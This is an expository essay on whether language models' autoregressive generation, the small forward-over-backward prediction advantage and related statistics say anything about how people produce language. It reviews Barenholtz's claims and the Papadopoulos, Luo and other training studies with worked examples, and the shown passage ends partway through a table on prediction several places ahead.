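# Do large language models' left-to-right generation and Zipf-law statistics tell us anything about human language production?

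## The argument that people produce language as language models do

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Most models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write one small unit at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Language production is psychologists' term for how people turn what they want to say into speech, writing or signing. Now that the models write fluently, some cognitive scientists think people and models produce language in fundamentally the same way. Elan Barenholtz, an associate professor of psychology at Florida Atlantic University, argues this most insistently.

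Part of Barenholtz's case is that the models work. The rest draws on experiments with readers and speakers, brain recordings, and three statistical facts. The statistical facts are that models predict text slightly better forwards than backwards, that their predictions get worse beyond the next word, and that word frequencies follow a regular pattern called Zipf's law. What these facts can tell us about people depends on what a model does when it writes and on what Barenholtz thinks people do.

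### How a model writes a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The linguist Futrell (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Colorless green thoughts", an echo of Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence. In the example, "sleep" has a probability of 0.3, "are" 0.2, "live" 0.1, "suddenly" 0.05 and "magically" 0.02, which leaves about a third for all other words.

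The program then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model takes the longer text as input and computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end. *Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay whose argument is close to Barenholtz's, uses the US Pledge of Allegiance as its example. A request to recite the pledge yields "I". The request plus "I" yields "pledge", and the request plus "I pledge" yields the start of "allegiance". A model that works this way is called autoregressive. Researchers say it writes left to right, meaning from earlier to later in the text, even in Arabic and Hebrew, which are read from right to left.

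Behind the loop is an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", treat each word as one token and ignore the end marker. Then

P(dogs chase cats) = P(dogs) × P(chase | dogs) × P(cats | dogs chase)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns "dogs" a probability of 0.01 as an opening word, "chase" 0.05 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.2 after "dogs chase". The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. An autoregressive model supplies the factors on the right, one per cycle.

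The identity holds whichever order we take the words in, though. The same probability also equals the probability that the third word is "cats", times the probability that the second is "chase" given that third word, times the probability that the first is "dogs" given the other two. Those factors might be 0.004, 0.1 and 0.25, and their product is again 0.0001. The chain rule holds for every text, however its author wrote it. If a poet chooses the rhyme word first and works backwards, the probability of the finished line is still a product of next-word probabilities.

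Three measures of prediction follow from this. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context, so unexpected words score high. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three words above have surprisals of 4.61, 3.00 and 1.61 nats. Their sum, 9.21 nats, is the surprisal of the sentence, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A model's average surprisal per token on real text is its cross-entropy loss, which training reduces by adjusting the model's internal numbers over an enormous quantity of text. For this sentence the loss is 3.07 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 21.5. Roughly speaking, this is the uncertainty of choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely words at each step.

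### What Barenholtz argues

Barenholtz made his argument most compactly in an undated exchange under a post on his Substack newsletter. A reader who had worked in language learning asked why anyone should think that people generate language by predicting the next token. Barenholtz replied with a list of evidence, which he said he was compiling into a paper he hoped to publish soon.

As of July 2026, the publication list in *Elan Barenholtz*, the MPCR Lab's profile of one of its co-founders, contained no such paper. The one listed paper on language models is about what researchers can infer from word associations, not about speaking. Readers have to piece together the full argument from the replies, talks, interviews and essays. Barenholtz published several of these essays in his newsletter between June 2025 and February 2026, including one on autogeneration, his central concept, and one on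 grammar as a by-product of generating language.

The first item on the list is what he calls sufficiency. Language models, he wrote, show that "language itself contains the structure for its own generation". He reasons that a model with no eyes, ears or body, and only text to go on, can continue a text coherently, so whatever it needs to do this must already be in the text. Barenholtz illustrates the point in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026) with clay tablets from a lost civilisation. Nobody can read them, but someone finds an algorithm that derives the right-hand side of each tablet from the left-hand side. This shows that the symbols predict themselves, which is a discovery about the symbols, whatever they mean. In the analogy, the tablets stand for the internet and the algorithm for a language model.

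He calls this property autogeneration and distinguishes it from autoregression. In the abstract of an August 2025 talk at the Wolfram Institute, he described autogeneration as a static property of how the parts of a body of text fit together, and autoregression as a process that uses this property to generate each output from the accumulated earlier ones. He added that the process has to be non-Markovian, meaning that it must draw on a long history rather than a fixed window of the last few words.

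Barenholtz also describes a small experiment that he thinks shows where the structure comes from. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, an undated conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, he recalls giving transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, number sequences that follow a simple rule, such as the Fibonacci sequence. The networks did badly. He concludes that they can only take on structure that the data already has and do not invent schemes of their own. He gives no figures, and the result concerns what a certain kind of network can learn, so it supports the claim about text but not the claim about people.

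Extending the claim from text to people takes a further argument. Barenholtz wrote that if speakers really relied on other machinery, such as rules of syntax or a connection between words and the world, the self-continuing structure of text would be "unaccounted for" and "extremely surprising to say the least". *Memory Isn't Real* reaches the same conclusion using Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply explanations without need. It argues that next-token generation demonstrably suffices for fluent language, and that a brain would sensibly use structure that is already there. One reply is that models which write in other orders also produce fluent text, so sufficiency does not single out next-token generation.

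Barenholtz next cites three statistical facts, which he calls "more granular fingerprints of autoregressive generation". The first is the arrow of time. When researchers train two identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one, the forward model ends up with a slightly lower loss. The second is the decline in prediction beyond the next token. A model that has to guess the word three places ahead does worse than one that has to guess the next word. The third is Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank, so the most common word in a large text appears about twice as often as the second most common and about ten times as often as the tenth. Barenholtz holds that generative prediction accounts well for such properties. In the Wolfram Institute abstract, he also names Zipfian distributions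 among the natural phenomena in which he sees the same autoregressive architecture at work. All three facts are observations of models or of finished text, so connecting them to a person in the act of speaking requires an argument.

Barenholtz turns last, and briefly, to the evidence from people. He says that production and comprehension are incremental, so people start speaking before they have the whole utterance ready and start interpreting before they have heard it all. Less predictable language takes more effort, and certain well-known errors increase with distance. His examples are garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers take a wrong grammatical turn and have to backtrack, and agreement attraction, where a nearby noun pulls the verb into the wrong number, as in "The key to the cabinets are missing". He also refers, without naming studies, to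 fMRI research (brain imaging that tracks blood oxygen) that uses representations like those inside language models. In a December 2025 keynote, *LLMs and the Brain*, he added priming without explicit memory, the advantage of recent items in recall, the limits of short-term memory, and brain activity that lingers and fades after a stimulus. *Memory Isn't Real* also cites research suggesting that infants pick up language by tracking how often one sound or word follows another.

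Much of this evidence, including the predictability effect, concerns how people understand language rather than how they produce it. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) describe how readers' predictions about upcoming words influence their reading behaviour, and call prediction a core principle of language comprehension. They also think that mainstream language models are becoming less useful for studying it. Using findings about readers as evidence about speakers requires assuming that comprehension and production share mechanisms.

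The reader who had asked the original question objected that learners try to work out what the other person means, not to guess the next word. The reader also asked whether a token for a human would be a speech sound, a word or something else. Barenholtz answered that people probably do learn by next-token prediction without noticing it, because they hear language word by word and find their expectations confirmed or violated. He said he didn't know what the human token would be, but that the details might not matter much as long as the brain represents discrete symbols and their statistics.

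### A strong claim and a weak one

Barenholtz makes the strong claim that speakers run the same kind of mechanism as language models, though this isn't always clear from his writing. In the podcast he says, "I think humans do operate autoregressively." He explains that people produce the next word on the basis of what came before, and that if language runs on its own internal statistics, no other mechanism can be doing the generating. In his Substack replies, he tells one reader that human language "is also an LLM", one that lives alongside an older, feeling, animal intelligence. He tells another that if next-token generation solves language, it seems unreasonable to propose a completely different mechanism in humans.

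Barenholtz makes the argument more cautiously in his May 2026 essay. He writes that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM" (quoted in Bishop and Cowley, 2026) and proposes that the brain may exploit the predictive structure already present in language. In *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, a sympathetic paper that tries to join his theory to an older school of linguistics, Bishop and Cowley read this as a claim about the body of text that past speakers have left behind, not about any particular process inside anyone's head. They add that this predictive structure cannot by itself account for even the simplest act of communication.

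The two claims differ in their level of analysis, a term psychologists take from the vision scientist David Marr. He distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The strong claim is about the procedure, while the weak claim can be about the problem alone, since a brain could benefit from the predictability of language through many different procedures. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) apply the same distinction to research on human prediction and hold, as their subtitle states, that explaining it takes more than probabilities estimated by a machine.

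Even the cautious wording is less cautious than it looks, because the sentence that Bishop and Cowley quote goes on to describe the brain generating words from the predictive structure of the previous ones, which is again a procedure. Without that part, the remaining claim is that the brain makes some use of statistical regularities in language, which is close to common ground, at least for comprehension. In the podcast, Barenholtz himself comes near to separating the structure from the procedure. He regards the autogenerative structure as beyond dispute. He believes that humans use autoregression, but he grants that a system could exploit the same structure "diffusion-wise", by guessing many tokens at once. A diffusion language model does this by starting from masked or noisy text and filling in many positions over several passes. Given that concession, the self-continuing structure of text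 cannot establish the strong claim alone, so the argument also depends on the fingerprints and the human evidence.

### Three meanings of "left to right"

"Left to right" can mean that a speaker says words one after another, chooses them in that same order, or speaks without a plan. One of these can be true of a speaker without the others.

Someone who says "My sister sold the car" says the words one after another because a mouth can say only one word at a time. All speech comes out in sequence this way, and so does a diffusion model's finished text when somebody reads it aloud.

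A speaker may not choose her words in the order she says them. She may have settled on "sold" and "car" before deciding between "my sister" and "Anna", and a listener could not tell from the sentence alone. An autoregressive model chooses words in order, so it does not fix "sold" until it has fixed "my sister".

Even if she does choose her words strictly from first to last, she may have had the whole event in mind before speaking and chosen each word to fit it. Theories of speaking use the term "message" for the meaning a speaker intends to express before or while choosing words. An actor reciting a monologue is an extreme case, because the actor says the words in order but knew all of them beforehand.

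Arguments that people produce language as models do often shift between these meanings. *Memory Isn't Real* states that people produce words one at a time and that earlier words influence each new one, "exactly like next-token prediction". The first claim is about output order, which nobody disputes, and the second is about how words are chosen. The May 2026 essay's claim that "We begin sentences without knowing how they will end" is about planning. In its pure form, this is the claim hardest to defend against the psychologist Karl Lashley's 1951 criticism of word-by-word chaining.

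Planning is also a matter of degree, for both speakers and models. *Memory Isn't Real* mentions research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model's internal activity reflected words several steps ahead. The essay calls this a ghost of probable futures rather than planning in the usual multi-step sense, because each token still comes from a single computation. Barenholtz similarly concedes to his Substack reader that next-token generation can take the future into consideration. But the more foresight the theory allows, the harder it becomes to tell a speaker who generates language this way from one who has a plan.

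### How much a finding can show

A finding can fit a theory perfectly and still give no reason to believe it, because the finding may fit a rival theory just as well. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one theory over a rival. It is the probability of the finding if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern in speech would appear with probability 0.9 if people chose each word from the preceding ones, and with probability 0.3 if they worked from a plan. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should, after observing the pattern, give the word-by-word theory odds of three to one, or 75 per cent. If the probability under planning were 0.85 instead, the ratio would fall to about 1.06, and the same person would move from 50 per cent to a little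 over 51. The pattern would then barely help to decide between the theories, even though the word-by-word theory predicts it just as well as before.

Under both theories, speech is certain to come out one word at a time. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, so this fact is not evidence for either theory.

When findings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so several modest clues can make a strong case. Ratios near 1 add little even when combined. Three independent findings at 1.06 give a ratio of about 1.19, which would move an undecided person from 50 to 54 per cent. The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The result also depends on the rival theory. A theory on which speakers ignore all statistical regularities would be easy to outperform, but doing so would support only the weak claim. To support the strong claim, the evidence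 must favour it over a theory on which speakers know the statistics of the language but begin from a message, or choose some later words before earlier ones.

Barenholtz reasons in this way himself. When he says that the self-continuing structure of text would be extremely surprising if speakers used other mechanisms, he is estimating that it is very improbable under the rival explanation, and that estimate can be examined. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), his one recent paper on language models, makes the same kind of comparison. Other researchers had recovered the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from a language model's internal activity, and many people took this as a sign that the model contains a representation of the world. Barenholtz ran the same analyses on static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that record only which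 words tend to occur near which others. The embeddings accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent of the variation in year of death. He concluded that recovering such information cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word association. The language models still did considerably better, at around 90 per cent, so the two explanations did not predict quite the same thing. Most of that gap closed when he used vectors for particular people and places in Wikipedia instead of vectors for the words in their names.

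## Why models predict text slightly better forwards than backwards

The arrow of time, one of Barenholtz's three statistical facts, is a small effect. In English, the forward model's final loss is usually less than one per cent below the backward model's. In French, the gap is closer to two and a half per cent. Barenholtz thinks the gap reflects how people produce language, forwards and one word after another. The gap is odd, though, because a perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions.

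### Why a perfect predictor has no preferred direction

The chain rule works in any order, so the surprisals of a text's tokens add up to the same total forwards and backwards. The number of tokens is also the same, so the cross-entropy loss cannot differ.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) illustrate this in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* with a miniature language of the 81 multiplication facts from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81, all equally likely and all with two-digit answers. Someone reading 3 × 4 = 12 forwards sees the 3 first. It is one of nine equally likely digits, so its surprisal is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The 4 adds another 2.2 nats, and the answer adds none because the two factors determine it.

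Someone reading backwards starts with the final 2. Twelve of the 81 facts end in 2, so this digit has a surprisal of ln(81/12), or 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve have the answer 12 (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), so the 1 has a surprisal of ln 3. The 4 is then one of four equally likely digits, so its surprisal is ln 4. After that, only a 3 will fit.

| Symbol in 3 × 4 = 12 | Surprisal forwards (nats) | Surprisal backwards (nats) |
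|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The total surprisal is ln 81 in both directions, as it must be for one fact out of 81, but it falls on different symbols. So only a difference in the total counts as an arrow of time, not a difference at one position in the text.

The equality also holds for every other fixed order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* by writing each conditional probability as the probability of the tokens revealed so far divided by the probability of all but the newest one. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete text.

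Real models only estimate these probabilities. A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities depart from the true ones. The entropy is the same in both directions, so any gap between a forward and a backward model has to come from the divergence. If the backward loss is 0.02 nats per token higher, the backward model's divergence is higher by the same amount. An arrow of time therefore measures how much harder one direction is to learn than the other, for a given kind of model and amount of training. It doesn't mean that earlier words contain more information about later words than the reverse.

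The lowest achievable loss is the same in both directions, even though English looks different in reverse. In English spelling a q nearly always comes just before a u, and in reversed English it comes just after one. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, distinguishes the lowest achievable loss from the time-reversal divergence, which measures how easily one could tell a text from its reversal and is presumably above zero for natural language. Sahasrabudhe also infers that matched forward and backward training runs should have indistinguishable learning curves. Measurements contradict this, and it doesn't follow from the equal losses, because two models can approach the same lowest loss at different speeds.

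### Guessing letters in both directions

The question is much older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess a text letter by letter, with the space as a 27th letter. They guessed each letter until they got it right, and Shannon counted the guesses. On one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 correctly at the first attempt.

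Shannon ran one experiment in reverse, in which the subject guessed the letter before the ones already known. With two samples of 101 letters from the same source, the subject got 70 letters right at the first guess going forwards and 66 going backwards. The number of letters that took more than eight guesses rose from four to nine. Shannon remarked that the backward task was "subjectively much more difficult", though the scores were only slightly poorer. He also noted that the theoretical uncertainty is the same in both directions. The uncertainty about the next letter, given the previous four, is the entropy of five-letter blocks minus the entropy of four-letter blocks, and neither entropy depends on the direction in which the blocks are read.

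With one subject and two different passages, a difference of four letters in a hundred is well within what chance would produce, so it is not evidence that people guess better in one direction than the other. The subject did surprisingly well backwards after a lifetime of reading forwards. Someone who could only predict later letters from earlier ones should have done much worse. However, a patient guesser can try several candidates and read each one forwards, and such slow guessing is very different from speaking.

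### Training the same model in both directions

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared language models that predict text forwards and backwards. They cut web text into slices and gave the forward model each slice as written and the backward model the same slice with its tokens reversed. The two models were otherwise identical and received the slices in the same order. Both started from a special marker token, so both had to predict every real token. The main pair had 405 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a context window of 256 tokens, the most text a prediction could draw on. They trained on about 27 billion tokens.

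In English, the forward model's final loss was 2.880 nats and the backward model's was 2.902, which is 0.76 per cent higher. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65 per cent. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, was roughly 17.8 forwards and 18.2 backwards in English, and 16.2 and 17.5 in French. Readers would not notice differences this small in a model's output.

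Papadopoulos and colleagues tested eleven languages, and their models predicted all of them better forwards than backwards. Among the other nine, the backwards penalty for 405-million-parameter models ranged from 0.94 per cent in Turkish to 2.4 per cent in Greek. Arabic and Hebrew fitted the pattern, as one would expect, since computers store their text in reading order. So did Tagalog, which puts its verbs first. The team repeated the Greek training four times from different random starting points and found a gap of 2.46 ± 0.18 per cent, so the choice of starting point does not explain it.

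Model size made a large difference:

| Parameters | Backward penalty, English | Backward penalty, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22.0 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The smallest English model did better backwards. So did the smallest English versions of two older types of network, the GRU and the LSTM, where the backward model led by 0.07 and 0.27 per cent. In the larger versions the forward model was ahead. The forward model's lead also grew as the context window lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on relations between distant parts of a text, which small models and models with short windows mostly miss. This makes sense, because with only two tokens a model has to learn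 how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction.

Luo and colleagues then tested the equality on a different kind of text, 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience publications. They trained 27 models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using three sizes (124 to 774 million parameters), three token orders (forward, backward and one fixed scrambling of the whole 1,024-token window) and three random starting points for each combination. Forward and backward perplexities correlated at 0.995 across 9,413 held-out passages, so passages that were hard in one direction were also hard in the other. The forward models were still consistently a little better, and their lead grew from 0.19 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. The scrambled models did worse than both by more than two standard deviations at every size, although in theory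 they could have reached the same loss.

Luo and colleagues think the earlier studies had serious flaws, and they criticize Papadopoulos and colleagues partly over the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A new tokenizer trained on reversed text produces different tokens, so the forward and backward models no longer receive the same sequence and the theorem doesn't apply. This is correct, but it isn't a problem for the main results, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used one ordinary forward tokenizer per language for those. They trained a reversed one only as a check, in Greek and French, in case the tokenizer itself had favoured the forward direction, and the gap stayed almost the same. The forward models also predicted text better under Luo and colleagues' own stricter protocol, so the two studies agree on the main finding.

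The gap also persists in larger models. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained matched forward and backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. The backward models learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss. The 7-billion-parameter backward model answered 39 per cent of the questions in a trivia benchmark correctly, against 57 per cent for its forward counterpart. The benchmark result is harder to interpret than the loss, because people wrote the questions to be read and answered forwards.

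### Results that seem to disagree

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that forward and backward losses are almost identical when a 7-billion-parameter model is trained from scratch. They attribute this to the model learning from texts in both directions at once. If so, their experiment differs from one that compares two separate models. A gap of less than one per cent is also very hard to see on a plot of two falling curves.

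Their more useful finding is that the gap varies from text to text. The differences clustered around zero, and more than half of the texts were easier to predict backwards. Books and scientific papers favoured forward prediction less than Wikipedia and general web pages did. The examples that most favoured forward prediction were repetitive, such as a software manual page and an advertisement for printer cartridges. Those that favoured backward prediction were coherent explanations, such as an article about ladybirds in the garden.

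Yu and colleagues also tracked the loss through the text. Backward prediction started out worse than forward prediction but improved as context accumulated and ended up better, while forward prediction stayed at about the same level. Shannon's argument about blocks rules out this pattern for a perfect predictor working on slices cut at random from an endless text. But whole documents have openings and endings that differ from their middles, so the crossing curves may partly reflect how documents begin and end. Luo and colleagues add that this comparison leaves out the first and last tokens, so the two directions cover different predictions. This matters much less in a long document than in a three-word sentence, where it would spoil the result.

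Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered the text more drastically to test whether models can learn languages that people could not. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on systematically damaged versions of it, some with reversed sentences and some with shuffled ones. Overall, the models learned ordinary English more efficiently. They did worst when each sentence was shuffled at random, and next worst when all sentences of the same length were shuffled in the same way.

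A fresh random shuffle destroys the original order for good, so the text becomes less predictable even for a perfect predictor. A fixed shuffle can be undone, so the ideal loss stays the same and only the learning becomes harder. Kallini and colleagues describe how such shuffles destroy information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Reversal keeps all those distances the same, which is probably why it worsens a model's predictions by only one or two per cent, while scrambling worsens them far more.

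Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the method to nine languages and in most cases found no difference between a language and its damaged versions, which included full reversal of each sentence. In some cases the models even did better on the damaged version. These results don't necessarily contradict the arrow of time, because Ziv and colleagues shuffled the sentences of their Wikipedia text before training, which removed any asymmetry in how sentences follow one another. That left only asymmetry within sentences, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had found hardly any gap over short distances.

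### What could make the backward direction harder to learn

Averaged over a whole text, the uncertainty about a token given everything before it equals the uncertainty given everything after it. This follows from the chain rule, and it rules out Yin and colleagues' suggestion that earlier context tells a model more about each token, on average, than later context does. Their suggestion also contradicts their own statement that the two directions have the same theoretical optimum.

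The other explanation is that one effect can have many causes, which makes it harder to infer the cause from the effect than the reverse, but this doesn't account for the gap because a language model has to predict both, and the total loss is the same in either direction. For example, in a set of four equally likely stories, a cat, a storm, a thief or a power cut sets off an alarm. Whether the model predicts the cause first or the alarm first, the cause adds ln 4 to the loss and the alarm adds nothing. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) describes an artificial task of this kind, in which the forward step is certain and the inverse step leaves K possibilities open.

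A workable explanation has to make one direction harder to compute, and Papadopoulos and colleagues built a language in which it is. Each line contains two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product with its digits reversed. In a shorter version a line would be 0019 × 0023 followed by 73400000, because 19 × 23 = 437. Multiplying is fairly easy, while recovering two large primes from their product is so hard that much of modern cryptography relies on it. The line contains the same information in either direction, about 17.6 nats. The team trained the 405-million-parameter design on a hundred million prime pairs and obtained these losses, in nats:

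| Predictor | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Trained, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Perfect, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Trained, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. The backward model lost about 3.9 nats because it could not identify which numbers are products of two primes, and another 8.4 because it could not factor them. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one with almost no error, since that takes only division. Luo and colleagues object that the experiment reverses the logic of the problem rather than the order of the tokens. But Papadopoulos and colleagues describe both models as reading the same strings from opposite ends, which is what the theorem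 requires.

Ordinary prose contains little factoring, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a milder version based on sparsity. A rule is sparse if each output depends on only a few inputs. Suppose a line has four binary digits, x1 to x4, followed by four more. The first new digit copies x1. The second is 1 if x1 + x2 is odd and 0 otherwise, and the third and fourth do the same for x2 + x3 and x3 + x4. A model predicting forwards never has to combine more than two digits, but a model predicting backwards has to combine all four new digits to recover x4. Inverting a sparse rule usually gives a less sparse one, and in experiments with 25-digit versions, the models learned sparser rules more easily.

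Sparsity has no built-in direction, though. A language whose rules were sparse backwards would be easier to predict backwards, so the forward advantage in human languages needs another explanation. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that it comes from how languages are learned. In their thought experiment, Alice wants to teach Bob a new way of speaking, and Bob learns by predicting what comes next. He can pick up a change only if it is simple in the forward direction. The changes that survive will then tend to be harder for Carol, an alien who predicts backwards. Over many generations, this would produce a language that is easier to predict forwards.

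The team tested one step of this mechanism. They trained models on an artificial language, changed a few entries in its rule and gave the models 400 more training steps. After six changes, the forward model had a loss of 0.367 and the backward model 0.387. After two changes, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference within the margins of error. The mechanism therefore works in a small artificial setting, but the experiment doesn't establish that it shaped any real language. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) similarly argue that language evolved for listeners who have to interpret speech in order and in real time, so models should be more uncertain on reversed text.

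The way discourse is organised may be another source of sparsity. People usually tell events in the order in which they happened, and they introduce a person or thing before referring back to it. Consider "Amara Osei opened the clinic in May. She closed it in June." For a forward model, the name is hard to predict and "she" is easy. A backward model meets "she" first, but the name is still hard to predict when it comes. A perfect predictor would do equally well in either order. But a forward model can learn to connect a pronoun with a name it has already seen, whereas a backward model has to keep track of an unnamed person and then predict a name that fits all the facts. That seems harder to learn, and Kallini and colleagues likewise remark that fully reversed English might have the syntax of a possible language but would badly disrupt such references.

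This account fits the finding that the gap grows with context length. It has trouble explaining why the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English, since speakers of both languages introduce people before calling them "she". Papadopoulos and colleagues leave that difference unexplained. Causal explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. Yin and colleagues think text is easier to predict forwards because causes come before effects, while Yu and colleagues suggest that working back from a known outcome is easier. A direct test would rearrange the events or references in a set of texts, leave the sentences otherwise unchanged, and retrain the forward and backward models.

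Luo and colleagues look for the cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token when making a prediction. Their forward and backward models gave extra weight to the nearest and most distant tokens, regardless of meaning, while the models trained on scrambled text behaved differently. This helps explain the poor performance on scrambled text, where related words are no longer close together. It explains less about the forward advantage, because neighbouring words are still neighbours in reverse. Recurrent networks without this kind of attention also predicted text better forwards, so at least part of the cause must lie in the text.

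### What the gap implies about speakers

The prime-number strings have a much larger arrow of time than any human language, though no speaker produced them. A program could work out a complete line before writing its first digit, or write the line from right to left, and the file would be the same. The forward model's loss would therefore be the same however the file was written, and so would the backward model's. So a strong arrow in a finished text is compatible with an author who knew the whole text in advance.

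The same is true of the proposed causes in human language. If the gap comes from relations that are easier to compute in one direction, it reflects what people talk about and how languages encode it, and a speaker with a complete plan would produce it too. If it comes from the order of events, an eyewitness who knows how the story ended will still tell it from the beginning. If languages have adapted to learners who predict what comes next, the gap reflects how people listen. A speaker who plans ahead could also serve such listeners, and might do so better.

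Text would also be easier to predict forwards if speakers really did choose each word from the preceding ones. A brain would have to work out each word from the earlier ones in a fraction of a second. A forward model would only have to learn that process, while a backward model would have to undo it. This is the best argument for Barenholtz's reading, and it makes his theory testable, since a consistent backward advantage would have counted against it. But we would expect the same result if speakers plan ahead and describe events in the order they happened, to listeners who predict forwards. The forward advantage is therefore only weak evidence for his theory, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

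The size of the gap is weak evidence for his case too. If it measured how far people speak word by word, French speakers would have to do so more than three times as much as English speakers, which nobody believes. The success of backward models also weakens the inference from models to people. On BrainBench, a test of picking the real abstract of a neuroscience study over an altered one, forward and backward models performed about equally well, and the larger ones matched or beat human experts. Luo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that transformers are general pattern learners and warned against treating their success with language as evidence of human-like mechanisms.

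Better evidence would come from texts whose order of production we know. Researchers could have a backward model write a large collection of texts, last token first, and then train new forward and backward models on them. If the forward advantage comes from the order in which an author chose the words, the new backward model should predict these texts better than the forward one. If it comes from the content and conventions of the language, which the original backward model has learned to imitate, the forward model should still do better. A reversal would mean that the order of production can affect how predictable a finished text is in each direction, and the forward advantage in human writing would then be stronger evidence about how people produce language than it is now.

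To test whether word-by-word production contributes to the forward advantage, one could compare spontaneous and prepared versions of the same story told by human speakers. If it does, the advantage should be larger in the spontaneous version, whereas an advantage that comes from the events themselves should be about equal in both. Yu and colleagues found that books and scientific papers lean less towards the forward direction, which is weak evidence for the role of word-by-word production, since authors plan such texts and revise them out of order. But books also differ from web pages in subject and in how repetitive they are, so the two versions of the story would have to match on both. To test the influence of listeners, one could look for a forward advantage in sequences that nobody had to learn by listening. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest looking in DNA and computer code. A forward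 advantage in DNA could not come from speakers or listeners.

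## Why prediction gets worse further ahead, and what models prepare in advance

Barenholtz's second statistical fact is that prediction gets worse beyond the next word. But the same pattern appears in texts produced in any order, because even a perfect predictor cannot, on average, predict a distant word better than a nearer one.

### Why a more distant word cannot be easier to predict

Suppose a reader has seen the first ten words of a text and guesses the thirteenth, three places ahead. She then sees the eleventh word and guesses again. If she is a perfect predictor, the extra word cannot make her guesses worse on average, because she could ignore it. The thirteenth word is now only two places ahead, so guessing two places ahead is at least as easy as guessing three, as long as it makes no difference where in the text she is.

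A source of text is stationary if its statistics do not drift from one place to another. For a stationary source, the argument in symbols is

H(X[t+k+1] | past to t) ≥ H(X[t+k+1] | past to t+1) = H(X[t+k] | past to t)

Here X[t] is the word at position t, "past to t" means every word up to and including X[t], and H is the entropy, the average surprisal for a perfect predictor. The first step holds because more information cannot raise the average uncertainty. The second holds because both sides are the average uncertainty about a word k places ahead, which is the same at every position in a stationary source. So as k increases, the uncertainty either rises or stays the same.

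A later word is sometimes easier to predict than the next one. After "the choice between", the next word could be almost anything, while "and" is a fair guess for the one after it. The rule can fail even on average if a predictor sees too little of the past. Suppose two people take turns to speak and each always repeats a favourite word. Someone who has heard only the latest word can predict the word after next but not the next one. The rule also assumes that text is stationary, and real documents are only approximately so.

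A chain built from two symbols, A and B, shows the size of the effect. Each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. The symbol two places ahead differs from the current one if exactly one of the two steps is a switch, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The table gives the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats.

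| Places ahead | Probability of a different symbol | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
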